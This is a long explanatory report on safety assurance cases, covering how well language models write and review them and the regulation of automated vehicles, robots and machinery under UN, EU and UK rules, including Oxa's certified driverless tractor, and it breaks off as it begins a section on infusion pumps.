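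Bloomfield tried this himself by asking ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims from a project report. He used the overlap between their lists to estimate the total number of defeaters, as ecologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many reappear in a second catch. From a list of 40, he estimated a total of about 70. He calls the figure speculative, partly because models trained on similar material tend to miss the same defeaters, which would make the estimate too low. Neither model found the specific defeater he considered most important, although they identified its general type.

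### Fluent cases and sound cases

Language models can also write assurance cases. A case can be well written, use the notation correctly and cite a document under each claim even if the evidence is false or does not support the claims. Reviewers could once take a clear, orderly document as a modest sign that its authors had thought carefully, but a model can produce such a document without anyone having done so.

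The newest measured results, from August 2026, come from Ikhwantri and colleagues' work on PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitoring system that uses machine learning to detect smoke and flames in camera images. A language model searched the maker's documents and wrote 70 short assurance cases covering seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 items of evidence in them, 307 (86.2%) cited a document. Ikhwantri and colleagues say that this measures traceability, not correctness. A citation to a test report would count even if the report concerned an old version of the software. The 49 items without a citation may be the most useful part of the result, since they point to documents the company might need to write.

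They trained a second model to check whether the text of each item supported the claim above it. It was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor, but the test had at most 30 examples, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The only human judge was the product's owner, who examined 60 of the model's decisions and rated the plausibility of its explanations 3.06 on a five-point scale.

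The same problem arises when language models review assurance cases, because a review can be coherent and informative and still miss an important flaw. Yu and colleagues tested four models and scored their reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on.

Small changes of wording can also make a case unsound. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements, and the model changed or lost the meaning of 36 of them, about 13%. In one, it dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations". Translating the statements back into English exposed many of the losses, but this check can miss a mistake in the first translation because the return translation repeats it.

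In a review for NASA, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined 14 works and concluded that none had shown LLMs to be effective for these uses. Eight of the works included a test. Some tested the model's knowledge of notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one of these, the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating their training data. The examples were also far smaller than a real safety case.

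The PATROLIoT study largely avoids the memory problem because its documents were private. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes than those tested in 2025. To find out, researchers need a measure of soundness, such as how many planted flaws a model or reviewer detects in a full-sized case.

### Whether AI should take over the struggle

Bloomfield asks whether AI would do any better than people, who already struggle to produce good assurance cases. His answer depends on why they struggle. Some of the effort goes into handling long documents and keeping references straight, which automation could usefully take over. But people also struggle because they are trying to understand the system, and that effort may be why they produce a good case.

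The warehouse robot's stopping calculation is a useful kind of struggle. Developers who work through it learn why the laser scanner alone can't protect someone walking towards the robot. A language model could write the same calculation in seconds and the case would look identical, but the engineer who later proposes a faster robot might not know why the 4-metre requirement exists.

Graydon and Lehman share this concern. They call thinking the hard part of the work, and doubt that automating the typing would save enough money to justify any loss of safety. Checking a model's argument is also a different job from writing one, and they say nobody knows how well people do the checking. They want experiments that compare the performance of people and model together against realistic alternatives, including a simple checklist of common defeaters. A model produced doubts that Viger's eight practitioners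 had not thought of, but he reports no comparison with a checklist, which might have prompted some of the same doubts at almost no cost.

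## What approval authorities require of automated vehicles

Governments have made safety cases central to the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles, although researchers have not shown that machines with assurance cases injure fewer people. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards, voted for the same technical rules in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves each vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a model that countries can write into their own law, including countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

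Both apply to road vehicles that do all the driving within an operational design domain, even if a person has to be ready to take over at the domain's limits. The examples here use a driverless minibus on a town route because the warehouse robot is not a road vehicle.

### Votes, objections and dates of effect

More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, and all of those voting supported it, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for GTR 26 under a separate 1998 agreement.

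Regulation 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. If more than a fifth of the 62 parties object (at least 13), the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force around 30 January 2027, although a country that accepts it may delay applying it.

GTR 26 has no comparable date because it doesn't bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each signatory is supposed to start incorporating some or all of a global regulation into national law, or write to the forum explaining why it can't. China has moved fastest. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721, covers new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and all types a year later. In January, China's representative told the drafting group that the corresponding national rules followed the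 UN draft but added more detailed provisions (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

### What the manufacturer hands over

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the January draft. The table shows how they apply to the minibus.

| Requirement | What the minibus's manufacturer provides | What the authority can do with it |
|---|---|---|
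| Safety management system | Procedures and responsibilities from development to operation, with regular internal and external audits | Check whether the company works as its procedures describe |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the minibus poses no unreasonable risk on its route | Challenge the argument and choose tests from it |
| Credible test environments | Reasons to trust the simulator, test track and road trials, with their limits | Reject a test method, or ask for a demonstration or more tests |
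| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigations and reports of safety-relevant events | Compare events on the road with the claims |
| Recorded driving data | Protected records in a standard format, with information for interpreting them | Reconstruct what the minibus did before a crash |

The safety case connects the other requirements. If the manufacturer claims that the minibus yields to people at crossings, the simulator has to represent them credibly, and the monitoring has to detect when the minibus fails to yield. A failure in service then becomes a defeater for a particular claim, and the manufacturer has to revise the hazard analysis in response.

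The management-system audit is process evidence, like TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo and Aurora. It can show that trained people reviewed the hazard log, but not that the log is complete.

Between April and June the drafters made mostly editorial changes, but they also amended the requirements for fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September 2026 Britain submitted a list of open questions about what a vehicle must do, report and record once it has brought itself to a safe stop. These questions matter because the most harmful part of the Cruise robotaxi's behaviour began after it had stopped.

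### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires an automated vehicle to be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes this as the regulation's general concept. More specific requirements are also qualitative. For instance, the vehicle's driving must not cause a collision, and it must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid.

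Regulation 157, an older UN rule for cars that keep themselves in a lane, sets a minimum following distance for each speed. In the text reproduced by Lexploria, the distance at 60 kilometres an hour is 26.7 metres. An inspector can measure that on a test track, but can't measure whether a car is "careful" until someone has decided what a careful driver does.

Under the new rules, the manufacturer makes that decision first and defends it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance, under which manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They may compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or combine methods. The guidance would not favour any one approach.

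The choice of reference driver can determine the result of the comparison. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a minibus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and the reference driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If that driver reacts in 0.75 seconds, the vehicle stops after about 24 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 kilometres an hour. A minibus that hits the pedestrian at 20 kilometres an hour would do better than the driver who reacts slowly but worse than the one who reacts quickly, and a manufacturer could call either driver careful in its report. The assessor therefore has to examine the reference driver as closely as the minibus.

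The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a behavioural definition for automated lane keeping, in which a careful driver is someone proficient enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition is easier to picture than a reaction time, but assessors still have to decide how it applies to a machine that may drive flawlessly for a week and then fail to recognise a person on the road.

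"Unreasonable risk" also depends on a comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's first approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defined risk as unreasonable if it exceeded that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, without mentioning careful drivers. Suppose manually driven minibuses average four injury crashes per million miles and those with careful drivers average two. An automated minibus with three would satisfy the EU's 2022 definition but fall short of the UN concept. Waymo's comparison is also with average drivers, so its record can't by itself establish equivalence to careful ones.

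### How an authority tests the argument

An authority can read the safety case, audit the company and run confirmatory tests. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, says regulators will also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

For confirmatory tests, the assessor chooses scenarios that suit the vehicle's features, its operational design domain and the claims in its safety case. Wording proposed by the European Commission, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow the assessor to run some of these scenarios in simulation if the simulator can represent them credibly.

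Such tests are too few to measure a low accident rate. They are more useful for checking the manufacturer's evidence. Suppose the safety case uses a simulator to predict that the minibus will stop 3 metres short of a dummy, but on the track it stops 1 metre short. Although the minibus avoided the dummy, the assessor has a reason to doubt every claim that depends on that simulator.

An assessor who selects test scenarios only from the safety case will repeat its omissions. Cruise's engineers had not considered that a person might be trapped under the car after a collision, so a test drawn from their scenarios would probably not have covered that case. The assessor also needs to use the system description to imagine scenarios that the safety case leaves out.

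The working party behind the rules submitted a guidance document on 13 November 2026. It covers evidence, safety-case structure, audits, test environments and monitoring after deployment, and is intended to make authorities apply the rules consistently. It has no formal status yet. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027, weeks after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

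Under a proposal on scope in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the document's examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory, and assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits. Manufacturers would therefore have no list of sufficient evidence to follow. Their evidence would be adequate if it supported the particular claim for the particular vehicle and domain. For example, a million simulated miles in dry weather may be ample evidence for a minibus that doesn't operate in rain, but almost no help in showing that one that does is safe.

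### One safety case, two legal routes

Under type approval, the minibus's manufacturer submits its safety case before selling the vehicle, and an official can refuse approval. Once one country has approved the minibus under Regulation 185, the manufacturer can sell it without further checks in other countries that apply the regulation. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that only receive another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The other countries therefore rely on the first authority's competence.

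The EU already had its own type-approval system, under a 2022 regulation that covers vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and cars that park themselves in set facilities. Member states can still regulate how these vehicles operate in local traffic. Covington's lawyers expect the EU to bring Regulation 185 into this system soon after its adoption.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal official approves a vehicle type beforehand. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective. A rule that manufacturers must persuade an assessor fits that requirement poorly, and Sidley concludes that the United States "almost certainly will not" write the UN text into its regulations. A US manufacturer may still prepare the same safety case to satisfy foreign authorities or to guide its own decision to launch.

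NHTSA is considering voluntary guidance for automated driving that would cover safety cases and safety management systems. The docket it opened on 31 July 2026 lists these among about fifteen proposed topics. Others include work zones and behaviour after a crash, where Waymo's and Cruise's vehicles have gone wrong. NHTSA will take comments until 31 July 2027, possibly longer, and plans to publish the guidance chapter by chapter. Before it finishes, Congress could pass the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, which would widen NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

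The two routes differ most when an argument contains a mistake. With type approval, an independent assessor may find it before the minibus carries passengers, whereas with self-certification NHTSA may learn of it only from crash reports, complaints or a recall. But the earlier check helps only if the assessor is thorough. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, who endorsed the work without reading the reports.

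### Cybersecurity and software updates

The minibus's safety case assumes that nobody tampers with the vehicle, and two older UN regulations address that assumption. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run an audited cybersecurity management system and to show that it has assessed and countered the threats to each vehicle type. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The manufacturer must know which software each vehicle carries, work out whether an update affects an approved function, and go back to the approval authority if it does. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the new global regulation as consistent with both.

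Separate safety and security approvals resemble the linked cases described earlier, so an assessor has to read the two approvals together to check that the security approval supports the safety case's assumptions.

The EU's 2022 regulation uses an identification number for the software relevant to approval. If the manufacturer retrains a minibus's pedestrian detector, the number should change, so the authority can tell that the vehicle no longer runs the approved version. A new colour scheme for the passenger screen should not change the number. Updates such as a network library patch that delays a brake command by a tenth of a second are harder to classify, because somebody has to analyse the patch to discover that it matters.

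In September 2026 the working party adopted amendments to both regulations on software identification and updates, and a supplement clarifying the scope of Regulation 155. In May, the drafters' list of unfinished work on the new rules still included "system updates and thresholds" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Great Britain's ten principles

Britain plans to require a separate authorisation after type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. In June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft Statement of Safety Principles to guide that decision.

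The ten principles say that a self-driving vehicle should:

- obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
- stay under control at all times
- predict, detect and respond to hazards
- adapt to road and weather conditions
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for everyone
- interact safely with all road users, above all the most vulnerable
- interact safely with the emergency services
- drive itself only within its designed limits
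- suit the territory where it operates

Some of these principles would catch problems that averages conceal. The sixth includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, so a reviewer could object that SMIRK, the simulated braking system, missed the construction worker far more often than other pedestrians. The tenth requires any data on human drivers to come from comparable places and from people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a developer would need to justify using statistics from Phoenix to assess a vehicle in Birmingham.

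The department set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, the minimum the Act allows. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable one, and that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules and could delay vehicles that would prevent injuries. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had favoured the careful-and-competent standard and 39% had opposed it. People in the department's public workshops accepted it more readily once they understood that it was stricter than average driving.

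The weakest step in the draft is the inference from behaviour to outcomes. The department considers that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. This is a reasonable inference for a human learner, because someone who drives well for an hour in front of an examiner has eyesight, judgement and knowledge of the world that will also serve on other days. Software can drive equally well for an hour and still contain a fault that no person has. For example, an examiner watching Uber's test car on a quiet afternoon might not have noticed the flaw in how it tracked pedestrians. The safety case therefore has to support the side-claim that the tested behaviours represent how the vehicle will act elsewhere.

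In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport-technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without those, two manufacturers could interpret "maintain safe margins" very differently.

### Why regulators did not set a number

Regulators require manufacturers to demonstrate safety themselves mainly because no practical set of tests could cover everything an automated vehicle may meet. The European Commission's 2022 regulation includes performance requirements and tests, but according to its preamble, these systems are so complex that the manufacturer must also demonstrate that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Manufacturers may also prepare specifically for a fixed test, and a car that stops for a standard dummy on a standard track may not stop for a child on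 a scooter.

A numerical accident target would avoid that problem but create others. The Department for Transport points out that early British fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, that accident rates vary by type of road, and that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Crash rates are also known too late to help decide whether to authorise the vehicle. Twenty minibuses each driving 100 miles a day would need more than five years to cover Kalra and Paddock's 3.9 million injury-free miles.

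These are good reasons not to rely on an accident target before launch, but an authority could still set other numerical limits and ask for a safety case as well. It could limit braking delay, missed pedestrians in a standard set of difficult encounters, or red lights run per thousand junctions. China's more detailed national provisions may eventually show how well this combination works.

Regulators also wanted rules that countries with different laws could share. The forum argues that common rules prevent fragmented national approaches and let manufacturers expand across markets, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party, denies that requirements were weakened to reach agreement. AAMVA (2026), the association of American state officials, also supported the draft's emphasis on performance over prescription.

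### Assessors, secrecy and foreign roads

According to their drafters, the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the management system, safety case and monitoring. An approval therefore depends heavily on who does the assessment. The fallacy study showed that two reviewers of the same safety case can notice quite different flaws, so two competent authorities could reach different verdicts on the same minibus without either breaking the rules.

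Mutual recognition makes this more serious. If a manufacturer can choose where to apply, it has a reason to pick the authority it expects to be quickest or least demanding, and every other country must then accept the approval. No one has shown that this will happen with Regulation 185, which has not yet taken effect, but the drafters have listed the mutual-recognition provisions for review. In October 2026 the European Commission also proposed harmonising the audits of safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Workshops where authorities compare how they apply the rules began that month, and they could help if assessors bring real cases as well as questions of wording.

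In its comments on draft approval rules, the safety campaign group ETSC raised a related objection that an audit is not enough to show that a vehicle will obey the traffic rules of other countries. It wants vehicles tested on those countries' roads, and it wants assessors to check that a vehicle detects when it crosses a border. The objection is convincing because a document can list every country's priority rules correctly while the software applies one of them wrongly.

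Outsiders can't make up for a weak assessment, because they don't see the evidence. Manufacturers report to the authority, and none of the duties described here requires them to publish their safety cases. They have fair reasons to withhold some of the material, since a full case would reveal designs to competitors and weaknesses to attackers. But an authority could still publish the top claims, the acceptance criteria, the conditions it excluded and the doubts it accepted, and let independent engineers look for what it missed. Britain's transport secretary will have to publish a yearly assessment of how self-driving vehicles perform, which will give the public results but not the reasoning behind each approval.

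### A laboratory on the road

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) criticises the EU's 2022 regulation more fundamentally. Authorities can't fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave among other people, so the regulation manages the uncertainty by confining the vehicle to an operational design domain, testing how the whole system behaves instead of how its components work, and moving much of the learning to public roads and to surveillance after sale. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the risks, and that the public have become subjects in an experiment that continues indefinitely.

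In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the new UN rules as a beginning and says the "true test" of automated vehicles will come from operational experience. Cruise's crash in San Francisco supports this view, because crashes of that kind are too rare for test driving to reveal reliably before launch.

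Using these vehicles therefore requires some learning on public roads. Rare side effects of medicines likewise appear only after many people have taken them, but a pedestrian can't refuse to share a street with a minibus the way a patient can refuse a drug. Eriksson's description is largely right, but it supports running the experiment properly more than it supports abandoning type approval. That would mean starting with few vehicles and low speeds, deciding in advance which events will halt the service, and reporting results to people who have no stake in them.

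The UN rules provide for monitoring and reporting, but parts of such a programme are still missing or under discussion. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and Japan asked the drafters to consider whether end-to-end models need separate requirements. Under the mandate for the next phase, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, at least two rounds of amendments are expected, with final drafts due by January 2029. If Regulation 185 enters into force on schedule, authorities will have been approving vehicles under it for almost two years by then.

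## What certifiers require of robots, medical devices and aircraft

The warehouse robot never leaves private premises, so the rules for automated vehicles don't cover it. In the European Union it counts as machinery, and its maker must attach a CE mark, declaring that it meets EU law, before selling it. From 20 January 2027, the main law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006.

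The regulation requires a risk assessment and a technical file, but not an assurance case. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file should describe the system's capabilities and limits, and how the maker developed, tested and validated it. A maker with an assurance case would already have most of this material, but makers can submit the same documents without an argument connecting them.

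### Protecting safety software from corruption

The Machinery Regulation introduces a requirement for "protection against corruption", which covers both accidental and deliberate changes. Together with the rules on control systems, it would affect the warehouse robot as follows.

| Requirement | Application to the robot |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not create a hazard | A phone or a technician's laptop can't make the robot move dangerously |
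| The maker identifies the software and data that safety depends on, and protects them adequately | The stop logic, the speed limit and the network's weights |
| The machine can always show which safety software it carries | Software release and version of the weights |
| The machine collects evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not | A log of updates and changed settings |
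| Control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks | False speed commands sent over the site's network |
| The log of safety software versions stays available for five years after each upload | Records that an authority can request after an accident |

The log helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't prevent an attack. If an attacker signs harmful software with the maker's stolen key, the robot will record it as a legitimate update.

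The regulation doesn't define "adequately". A planned standard, EN 50742, should make the term more precise. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it comply with the requirements it covers. Minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publication. IBF Solutions' article on the standard still describes it as a final draft. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November the expert group approved a chapter of official guidance on corruption.

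Many manufacturers asked to postpone these requirements until the EU's wider cybersecurity law applies, but in April the Commission expected no delay. Until the standard is ready, manufacturers can use their secure-development lifecycle records to show what they did, but they can't rely on a presumption of compliance.

### When a notified body has to be involved

Makers of most machines assess their own products, but the EU Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, to assess products in six categories. Two of these categories concern safety functions that use machine learning, one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine.

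The maker can choose among three procedures. A notified body can examine the design and certify the type, approve and supervise the maker's whole quality system, or check each machine individually. A type certificate lasts up to five years.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) states that, for a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system and not the complete machine. This is a poor fit for safety arguments about machine learning, because an acceptable miss rate depends on the rest of the machine. If the notified body takes the robot's stopping distance from the maker's risk assessment, the certificate may depend on a figure that no independent party has measured.

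Makers can also influence whether the requirement applies. The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. In the robot's original design, only the network can stop the robot in time when somebody walks towards it, so the network performs a safety function. If the maker adds the speed limit based on the laser scanner, the robot will be slow enough even when the network misses someone. The maker could then argue that the network only makes deliveries smoother.

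This gives makers a good reason to put safety into simple parts that engineers can verify. It also tempts them to relabel a network without changing the design. A maker that wrongly decides it doesn't need a notified body may never have to defend that decision unless an authority inspects the product or somebody gets hurt.

The rule may affect few products at first. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards bodies said that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

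### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The two machine-learning categories cover safety functions that depend on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Most neural networks in machines are frozen, meaning their weights stay the same after training until the maker installs new ones. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen network counts.

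Several parts of the regulation suggest that "self-evolving" doesn't cover a network that is frozen after training. If every trained network were self-evolving, the drafters could have written only "using machine learning approaches". The regulation also requires makers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network doesn't evolve. Another provision forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including in a "learning phase", if the change could be hazardous. This suggests that the drafters had in mind machines that learn in use.

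But that prohibition can also support the opposite reading, that the categories include frozen networks. Few makers would let a machine rewrite its own safety function, and the regulation leaves them little room to do so. If the categories covered only such machines, they would be almost empty. The criteria for requiring a notified body also fit frozen networks. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and both problems exist whether or not the weights change after sale.

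Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broad reading, arguing that a frozen network's behaviour still came from an adaptive process and can be just as hard to predict. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It concedes that the regulation contains no explicit definition.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions, and according to IBF Solutions, the group had still not agreed on the guide's chapter on them by November. The finished guide will not be binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

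The narrow reading fits the wording better, although the broad reading better serves the purpose. A cautious maker would involve a notified body, because wrongly relying on the narrow reading could force the maker to withdraw its robots from the market. The broad reading also makes sense for safety, since a detector that has stopped learning can miss a crouching worker as easily as one that keeps learning.

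Many makers will freeze the network in each release but retrain it every few weeks on recordings from customers' robots. The fleet's behaviour then evolves, although no robot changes its own behaviour. The text doesn't clearly cover this arrangement, which may become the most common one.

### Machinery's new place under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Machinery makers expected to apply it alongside the Machinery Regulation, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed that arrangement.

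The amendment moved machinery onto the same list as cars and aircraft, which are regulated by their own sectors' laws. IBF Solutions explains that being part of a machine covered by the Machinery Regulation is no longer enough to make a system high-risk under the AI Act. The system can still be high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to monitor workers' performance.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for high-risk systems are supposed to become part of the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission has to add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and member states. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

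Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly performs functions that once depended on mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and that workers may die if it fails. The objection has some merit, because nobody can yet compare the delegated acts with the requirements they replace. From January 2027 until those acts apply, a notified body checking a robot's detector will have no detailed legal requirements for its training data.

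However, the amendment kept the Machinery Regulation's existing requirement for a notified body. It also postponed the AI Act's requirements for other regulated products to the same date in August 2028. Whether workers lose protection therefore depends mainly on what the Commission writes.

### Reporting and patching under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union (2024) adopted the Cyber Resilience Act to deal with widespread vulnerabilities in digital products, inconsistent security updates and buyers' difficulty in telling which products are secure. It applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including the warehouse robot. Medical devices, type-approved vehicles and certified aviation products have their own rules.

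The maker must assess cybersecurity risks, use secure default settings, and deliver the robot without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also keep a software bill of materials and fix flaws throughout a support period. That period has to reflect how long customers are likely to use the product and normally lasts at least five years. A maker that expects warehouses to keep a robot for fifteen years would have trouble justifying only five years of support.

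When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines don't apply when a researcher privately reports an unexploited flaw, as happened with several robots in 2025, although the maker still has to deal with the flaw.

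| Date | Change for the robot's maker |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties began, including for products already on sale |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation applies |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

### Robot arms, driverless trucks and humanoids

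The best-known robot safety standard, ISO 10218, covers industrial robot arms. Its 2025 edition has one part for the arm's manufacturer and another for the company that installs it. The standard now treats collaboration with people as a property of the application, not the arm. The installer has to assess the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings as well as the arm, because an arm that is harmless when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife. The installer's part also incorporates earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press against or strike different areas of the body.

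The new edition adds cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. It doesn't provide a method for showing that a neural network detects people reliably enough.

The warehouse robot fits better under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, which requires the system that detects people to meet performance level d. At this level, dangerous hardware failures must occur less than once in a million hours on average. A laser scanner can meet the requirement through redundant circuits and self-tests. But if a neural network fails to detect a worker in a dark jacket while every circuit works, the failure rate doesn't include the miss, because no hardware has failed.

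Humanoids raise a different problem because they fall over when they lose power, whereas most safety standards are based on the assumption that losing power makes a machine safe. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall topples from upright about its feet, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than 20 times the speed treated as harmful in the warehouse robot's case. A real humanoid would partly fold at its joints, but it could still injure somebody beside it.

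A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. The Machinery Regulation already makes some allowance for such robots. It normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors after stopping, but allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. It also requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks. A humanoid's maker could therefore argue for a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches before it cuts the power. The maker would need evidence that the crouch works with a load, on a slope and after a push. The balancing software would then be part of the emergency stop and would need evidence as strong as that for the other parts.

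### Oxa's driverless tractor

In December 2026 the British company Oxa announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its driverless terminal tractor under the new regulation. The vehicle tows trailers around ports and logistics yards. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD says the tractor is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

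Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, calls the certificate a "world-first for Physical AI". TÜV SÜD's statement is narrower and concerns only its own certificates. TÜV SÜD had already assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept of another driverless tractor, Fernride's, under the old directive, and EVMagz reports that Embotech's tractor received a type-examination certificate covering functional safety and cybersecurity. Oxa's certificate is new because a notified body accepted AI in the safety function itself.

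TÜV SÜD had to assess the vehicle without harmonised standards for AI. It says in *Preparing for the EU Machinery Regulation* that it developed its own processes and test procedures. Another notified body could use different procedures and reach a different verdict on the same vehicle.

Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) adds that Oxa takes responsibility for the whole vehicle, not just the driving software. Oxa is therefore answerable for how the software and brakes work together, even though the law requires a notified body to assess only the AI system. Businesses that use the tractor must still assess the risks at their own sites.

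The announcement leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the result:

- how often the tractor fails to detect a person, and how many encounters support that figure
- how much of the protection depends on AI and how much on simpler sensors or speed limits
- the weather, lighting, speeds and types of site that the certificate covers
- whether the network is frozen, and which updates require another assessment
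- whether Oxa submitted an argued safety case, and which doubts TÜV SÜD accepted

The certificate is reasonable evidence that competent outsiders examined the design, but the public can't tell how safe the tractor is. The AI might add only a little protection if the tractor also has a laser scanner that can stop it for any obstacle. If the AI is the only thing that can stop the tractor in time, the same certificate would be a much greater achievement and would need much stronger evidence.

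Certification also applies to a specific configuration. Oxa says its system can be fitted to existing vehicles, but a heavier tractor with older brakes needs more distance to stop. Under the regulation, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a business that retrofits the system may have to get its own assessment.

Guidance from notified bodies lets makers use such certificates only from 20 January 2027. The first tractors are going to Dubai, where an Oxa joint venture will run them in ports. If ten tractors each met 50 people a day, they would have 30,000 encounters in 60 days. If there were no misses, those encounters would support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000, but only if Oxa counted them and published the result.

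### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended assurance cases for one type of medical device, the infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of harm or malfunction involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Common causes included software defects, confusing controls, and mechanical or electrical faults.

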